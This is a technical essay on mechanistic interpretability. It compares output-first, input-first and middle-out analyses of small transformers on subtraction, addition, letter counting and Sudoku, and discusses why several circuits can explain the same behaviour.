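More than one account of a network can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate account. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. They also started from two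 candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded correctly to interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Training a network on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but only up to about four tasks. Larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

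Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the name task. They trained a search to keep as few connections as possible, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With either set kept and all other connections set to zero, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on every test prompt. They argue that the two sets differ from backup heads, which become active only when something else fails, because both sets are present in the intact model.

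The result shows that more than one circuit can do the task, but it is less clear that the intact model uses both. The search could choose among about 32,000 connections, and the test compared only the scores of two names. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first set of connections, accuracy fell to 46%, although more than 90% of the second set remained. This suggests that a circuit can do the task on its own without being what does it in the full model.

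Yavuz measured how often smaller groups of neurons have substitutes. The prompts were two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, which usually changed the model's answer to the intermediate one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B rank "Simba" above "Scar".

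Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 question–model pairs. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense, since many small changes can reverse a small logit difference. Analysts should therefore report the original logit difference whenever they claim that a group of neurons is necessary or unique.

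Whether several valid accounts are a problem depends on what they are used for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. They suggest stricter criteria for someone who wants to know how the model works, such as requiring an account to cover all of the model's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out. Wu and colleagues' proof comes close to this standard, because the third step counts every difference between the idealised weights and the real ones against the account.

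## Starting from the inputs instead

After the subtraction model predicts a plus or minus sign, it has to predict the number that follows. The analysis of this second prediction went in the opposite direction, from the tokens forward to the logits. The number is much harder to predict than the sign, so comparing the two analyses isn't a fair test of the two directions, but it does show where each one has difficulty.

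### Attention and pre-activations

The model predicts the number at the sign's position, after seeing something like "46 − 16 = +". The author began with the attention patterns there. Head 3 attended to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller one, while heads 1 and 2 spread their attention roughly evenly over all the tokens. To test this description, the author zeroed the attention of heads 1 and 2 and made heads 3 and 0 attend only to the larger and smaller numbers, respectively. The loss fell from 0.0181 to 0.0168, so the differences between the real patterns and these simplified ones are noise that slightly hurts the model's predictions.

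The heads swap numbers when the sign changes, so the neurons always receive the larger number through head 3 and the smaller one through head 0. The neurons can then use the same calculation for both signs. Averaging the attention over all prompts would hide this swap, just as it hides the waves in the addition model's attention.

It is less clear how the heads find the larger number. The query at this position comes from the sign token, so head 3 may read $a$ after a plus and $b$ after a minus, as the rule is written. The heads could instead respond to the size of the numbers through their keys. Both explanations predict the same patterns whenever the sign is correct. A false sign, as in "46 − 16 = −", would distinguish them, because head 3 would switch to 16 only if it follows the sign.

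Next, the author computed what heads 0 and 3 add to each neuron's pre-activation for every number they might attend to. The results were straight lines plus waves, at frequencies of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per number. In many neurons, the waves also grew and shrank across the range of numbers. The author added terms to the formula to describe this, and dropping them raised the loss more than tenfold.

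A simpler formula described the total pre-activation. With $p$ for the larger number and $q$ for the smaller,

$$z_j \approx m(p-q) + n + A_1\cos(\omega p + \varphi_1) + A_2\cos(\omega q + \varphi_2).$$

Each neuron has its own constants and one of the three frequencies. The table shows the result of putting each part of the account into the model.

| Change to the model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
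| None | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Idealise the attention | 0.0168 | Not reported |
| Rebuild the pre-activations from the tokens | 0.0341 | 99.68% |
| Replace the pre-activations with the simpler formula | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| Replace the activations with a formula | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| The same, with one term multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% |

The account is very good up to the ReLU. The simpler formula makes eight errors in 10,000 prompts, compared with six for the intact model.

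### The unexplained factor of 2π

The drop to 19.79% came when the author also replaced the ReLU's output with a formula. Write $\alpha = \omega p + \varphi_1$ and $\beta = \omega q + \varphi_2$. Apart from the straight-line trend, the formula for the activation was

$$\tfrac12\,(A_1\cos\alpha + A_2\cos\beta) + A_3\cos\alpha\cos\beta .$$

The product matters most because it combines the two numbers. Multiplying the fitted $A_3$ by 2π brought the accuracy back to 98.79%, but the author could not explain the factor.

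A calculation for an idealised neuron, with two waves of equal strength and no trend, suggests why this step is so delicate:

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta) \approx 0.41 + 0.5\,(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta) + 0.54\cos\alpha\cos\beta .$$

The waves in a single number account for about 74% of the activation's variance and the product for only 22%, so a formula can fit the activations quite well and still get the product, which is the important part, wrong. Multiplying 0.54 by 2π makes the formula's error about six times the neuron's whole variance, so the boosted formula describes each neuron very badly. Its high accuracy shows that a strong product term can produce the right answers, but not that the real neurons contain one of that size.

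The trend probably adds to the problem. The author subtracted it from the activations, fitted the waves and the product, and then added it back. But ReLU acts on the trend and the waves together. Where the trend is very negative, the neuron is off, but the formula can give it a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron never has. Where the trend is very positive, the neuron is always on and produces no product. In the idealised neuron, the coefficient of 0.54 drops to 0.43 with an offset of 0.5 and to zero with an offset of 2, so no single value of $A_3$ can be right for the whole grid. An inflated $A_3$ may be compensating for this. One way to check whether 2π is special would be to try factors of 3, 10 and 20 and see if they work about as well.

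### What the output weights could have shown

The author looked at the neuron-to-logit matrix last, and found that it had peaks at the same three frequencies, plus a slow wave at 0.01. In the wavy neurons the author plotted, the output weights had the same frequency as the activations. For a candidate answer $c$, such a neuron's output weight is roughly a multiple of $\cos\gamma$, where $\gamma = \omega c + \varphi_3$. Its product term then contributes a multiple of

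$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta\cos\gamma = \tfrac14\big[\cos(\alpha-\beta-\gamma) + \cos(\alpha-\beta+\gamma) + \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) + \cos(\alpha+\beta+\gamma)\big].$$

The useful term is $\cos(\alpha-\beta-\gamma)$, which contains $p-q-c$. If every neuron has $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 - \varphi_2$, the phases in this term cancel, so it peaks at the right answer in every neuron. The other terms keep phases of $2(\varphi_1-\varphi_2)$, $2\varphi_2$ and $2\varphi_1$, which differ from neuron to neuron. If those phases are spread evenly around the circle, these terms cancel in the sum over neurons, as do the waves that depend on a single number.

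The author suspected that the phases eliminate the terms containing $p+q$, but ran out of time to test this. Eliminating those terms wouldn't be enough, because the term containing $p-q+c$ favours wrong answers and must also cancel. Plotting $\varphi_3$ against $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$ would have tested the whole idea using constants that are easy to fit.

Later work on modular addition makes this relation plausible. Subtracting $q$ is the same as adding $-q$, which reverses the sign of $\varphi_2$, so in addition the output phase should be the sum of the input phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) measured the phases in a trained two-layer network and found this relation in each neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the relation is sufficient: if the input phases are random and independent, a ReLU network with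 these output weights gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 512-neuron network that adds modulo 23 and reads both numbers through the same weights. The two input phases are therefore equal, so the output phase is twice the input phase, as Yip and colleagues had found in their transformers. Within a frequency group, the phases were spread almost evenly, which the cancellation requires. He, Wang and colleagues describe single neurons as noisy and compare the sum over neurons to a majority vote. An analyst who works forward one neuron at a time cannot see that the noise will cancel, because it cancels in the output weights.

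Starting from those weights would also have made a ReLU formula unnecessary. The four frequencies in the neuron-to-logit matrix give eight directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The author could have projected the actual activations onto these directions, as Nanda and colleagues did with ten directions in the addition model. The projections measure how strongly the neurons jointly represent functions of $p-q$, after everything irrelevant has cancelled.

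The logits can also show that an account of the neurons is incomplete. Yip and colleagues' account implied that the logits should follow the pizza formula, but that formula explained only 86% of the logits' variance, while the clock formula explained 98%. This gap led them to find a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. The wave helps the right answer most where the pizza signal is close to zero. Across 151 trained models, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency. Someone working forward would also have seen the wave, but would have had little reason to treat it as more than a small imperfection.

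### What each direction tends to miss

Working back from the output keeps the analyst focused on what affects the answer. In the addition model, an analyst who starts at the embedding has to explain a sixth frequency, and finds out only near the end that the later parts hardly use it. Similarly, all 512 neurons in the subtraction model were fitted, including some very irregular ones, before it was known how much each one mattered.

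An analyst who starts at the output can mistake a good description of the logits for an explanation. The first account of the addition model, for example, did not explain how the neurons multiply. In the networks that combine permutations, the evidence for cosets came from the pre-activations, not the logits. Starting at the output also reveals little about routing. The sign analysis took the attention patterns as given, and an analyst who did the same for the number would have had no reason to ask why heads 0 and 3 swap roles.

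Starting at the inputs can reveal an arrangement like that exchange, which few people would think to look for. But this approach gives the analyst no way to tell what to ignore. That is manageable with one layer and 10,000 prompts. In a deep model, each layer adds more heads and neurons, and the analyst may describe thousands of them before reaching anything that affects the answer.

### Finding the inputs that share an activation

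An analyst can also start in the middle. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, do this by asking which inputs produce nearly the same activation. If every sentence with John as its subject gives a head the same output, and other sentences don't, then that output carries the subject's name and nothing else. For an input $x_0$ and an activation $f$, they define the set

$$\{\,x : D(f(x), f(x_0)) \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

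where $D$ is a measure of distance. In their small models, they used the distance divided by the length of $f(x_0)$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Checking every possible input is usually impossible, so the analyst can train a second transformer to generate inputs from an activation. The analyst then runs each generated input through the original model and measures how far its activation is from the original one, to check whether it belongs to the set of inputs with similar activations. The generator could still miss a whole class of inputs, which would make the activation look more specific than it is. For a task as small as two-digit subtraction, the analyst can compare all 10,000 prompts directly.

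One of their models counted letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it had to answer 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. In another example, the letter was "g" and the count was 3. Before the first MLP layer, inputs with three or four "g"s had activations similar to this example's at the letter after the bar. After that layer, only inputs with three did. At the colon in the next layer, the activations still depended on the count but hardly on the letter, so an input with three "c"s had similar activations too. A patching experiment can show that information travels along this route, but not that the model has dropped the letter and kept the count.

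Huang and colleagues' three-digit addition model shows how this can explain errors. To predict the first digit of the answer, three heads in the first layer bring in the hundreds digits and the fourth brings in the tens digits. The model does not consistently use the ones digits. This matters for a sum like 345 + 257, where the tens digits add to 9 and the first digit depends on a carry from the ones. They found that this gap accounts for all the model's mistakes on the first digit.

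In GPT-2 small, the method agreed with Wang and colleagues' reading of 23 of the 26 heads in the name circuit. It also revealed, without anyone having to guess it first and design special prompts, that S-inhibition heads carry position information. But an activation can contain information that later parts of the model ignore, so Huang and colleagues confirmed their findings with patching. Another weakness is that the distance treats all directions in the activation equally, while later parts may read only a few of them.

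### Working outwards from an intermediate quantity

If the analyst can guess something the model is likely to compute along the way, they can test for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from the activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used probes on an eight-layer transformer that solves 97.5% of Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once.

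In the middle layers, probes were perfect at predicting which digits could still go in a cell and whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or box. Probes for the digit in each cell, the obvious guess for what the model tracks, never exceeded about 80% accuracy.

The geometry of the probes suggests that the last of these is the basic quantity. A digit is possible in a cell if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box, so the cell's probe could be the sum of three vectors, one each for its row, column and box. If these vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, the probes for two cells that share only a row, a column or a box should have a cosine similarity of $1/3$, and the probes for two cells that share both a row and a box should have $2/3$. The measured values were about 0.33 and 0.65.

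Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested whether the model uses this information. They altered the residual stream to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. In the fourth layer, this lowered the digit's logit by about 25 from an average of 16.8 and changed the top prediction in more than 99% of cases.

From there they worked in both directions. Going back, they found heads that attend to particular rows, columns or boxes and lower the logits of digits already there. Ablating three such heads raised the logits of illegal moves in the heads' own regions by 0.9 to 1.7, but not in other regions. Going forward, they found 91 neurons in the last MLP layer that each fire when only one digit is possible in a particular cell, with at least one neuron for each of the 81 cells. Ablating the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered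 the correct digit's logit by 11.4.

These neurons raise the logits of all nine digits for their cell by nearly the same amount. They affect which cell the model fills next, not which digit it writes there, because the right digit usually already ranks highest before they act. An analyst who started with the logit difference between two digits in the same cell would therefore miss all 91 neurons. Kniazev and Fijalkow started in the middle instead, but they do not explain how the heads select the positions they attend to.

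A wrong guess about the intermediate quantity can also waste time. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) started from a mathematical description of addition and rejected two hypotheses about their five-digit model before finding one that held up. They took the heads and MLP layers that ablation had shown to matter and plotted their outputs along the main directions of variation. Several of these plots showed three clusters, depending on whether a pair of digits adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. A sum of 9 produces a carry only if there is a carry from the column to its right.

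Huang and colleagues found the same special case by a different method. Their model usually represented the two tens digits separately, but represented only their sum when that sum was 9. The two methods agree on two separately trained models, which is better evidence than either result alone.

### Other meanings of "top-down"

Papers on these methods use "top-down" and "bottom-up" in conflicting ways. *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses "top-down" for work on a model's representations as a whole, and classes mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up. *UniCog* (2026) follows this usage and counts probing as top-down, while *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) classes causal tracing and the logit lens as bottom-up. On these definitions, almost everything described here is bottom-up, including the analyses that start from the logits.

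*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a top-down study as one that starts with a behaviour or with coarse components and moves to finer ones. This includes causal analyses that test whole layers or heads before looking at neurons. The review adds that the boundary between top-down and bottom-up studies is often unclear in practice.

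*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) distinguishes top-down analysis, where the analyst proposes an algorithm and looks for it in the network, from bottom-up analysis, where the analyst finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues call these strategies "what-then-where" and "where-then-what". Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding components for given roles and finding roles for given components. Sun and Toneva note that choosing candidate algorithms is largely guesswork, and that a match doesn't prove the model uses the algorithm.

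Starting from the components still involves guesswork. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns that bottom-up methods have their own assumptions, which can mislead if unexamined. In the input-first subtraction analysis, for example, the author already knew the three frequencies from an earlier look at the model and chose formulas to suit them.

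### Choosing where to start

| Consideration | Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One layer | The output, then the inputs, meeting at the neurons |
| Depth | Several layers | The output, then an intermediate quantity if the trace has too many branches |
| Input space | The analyst can run every input | Either end, since plots are cheap |
| Input space | Too many inputs to run | The output, on matched pairs of prompts |
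| Knowledge of the task | The analyst can name a likely intermediate quantity | The middle, with probes and patching |
| Knowledge of the task | The analyst has no good guess | The output, to find the important parts, then the inputs that share their activations |
| Question | Why did the model give this answer? | The output |
| Question | Why does a head attend to this token? | The inputs, through the queries and keys |
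| Question | How do the neurons combine two inputs? | The pre-activations and output weights together |

Instead of studying a deep model directly, it may be easier to study a smaller one that works the same way. Sun and Toneva propose a test of whether two models work the same way that doesn't require an explanation of either. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether each model's representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score near 1 means that this comparison doesn't distinguish the two models. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two families. An explanation of a small Pythia model might therefore apply to a larger one, but probably not to GPT-2.

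For a small model, the following routine combines both directions:

1. Divide the output among the neurons, and find the directions in the neuron-to-logit matrix that carry the answer.
2. Look at the attention patterns prompt by prompt. Then work out what the heads add to the pre-activations of the neurons that matter.
3. Fit a formula to those pre-activations and put it into the model, with the real nonlinear function still in place. Measure the loss.
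4. Project the real activations onto the directions from step 1 to see what the neurons compute together.
5. Look for a rule that connects each neuron's input weights to its output weights and explains how the formula in step 3 leads to the result in step 4. In the subtraction model, the rule to test is $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 - \varphi_2$.
6. If no rule works, leave the real nonlinear function in the account and report the gap. Adjusting a constant until the accuracy recovers only hides it.
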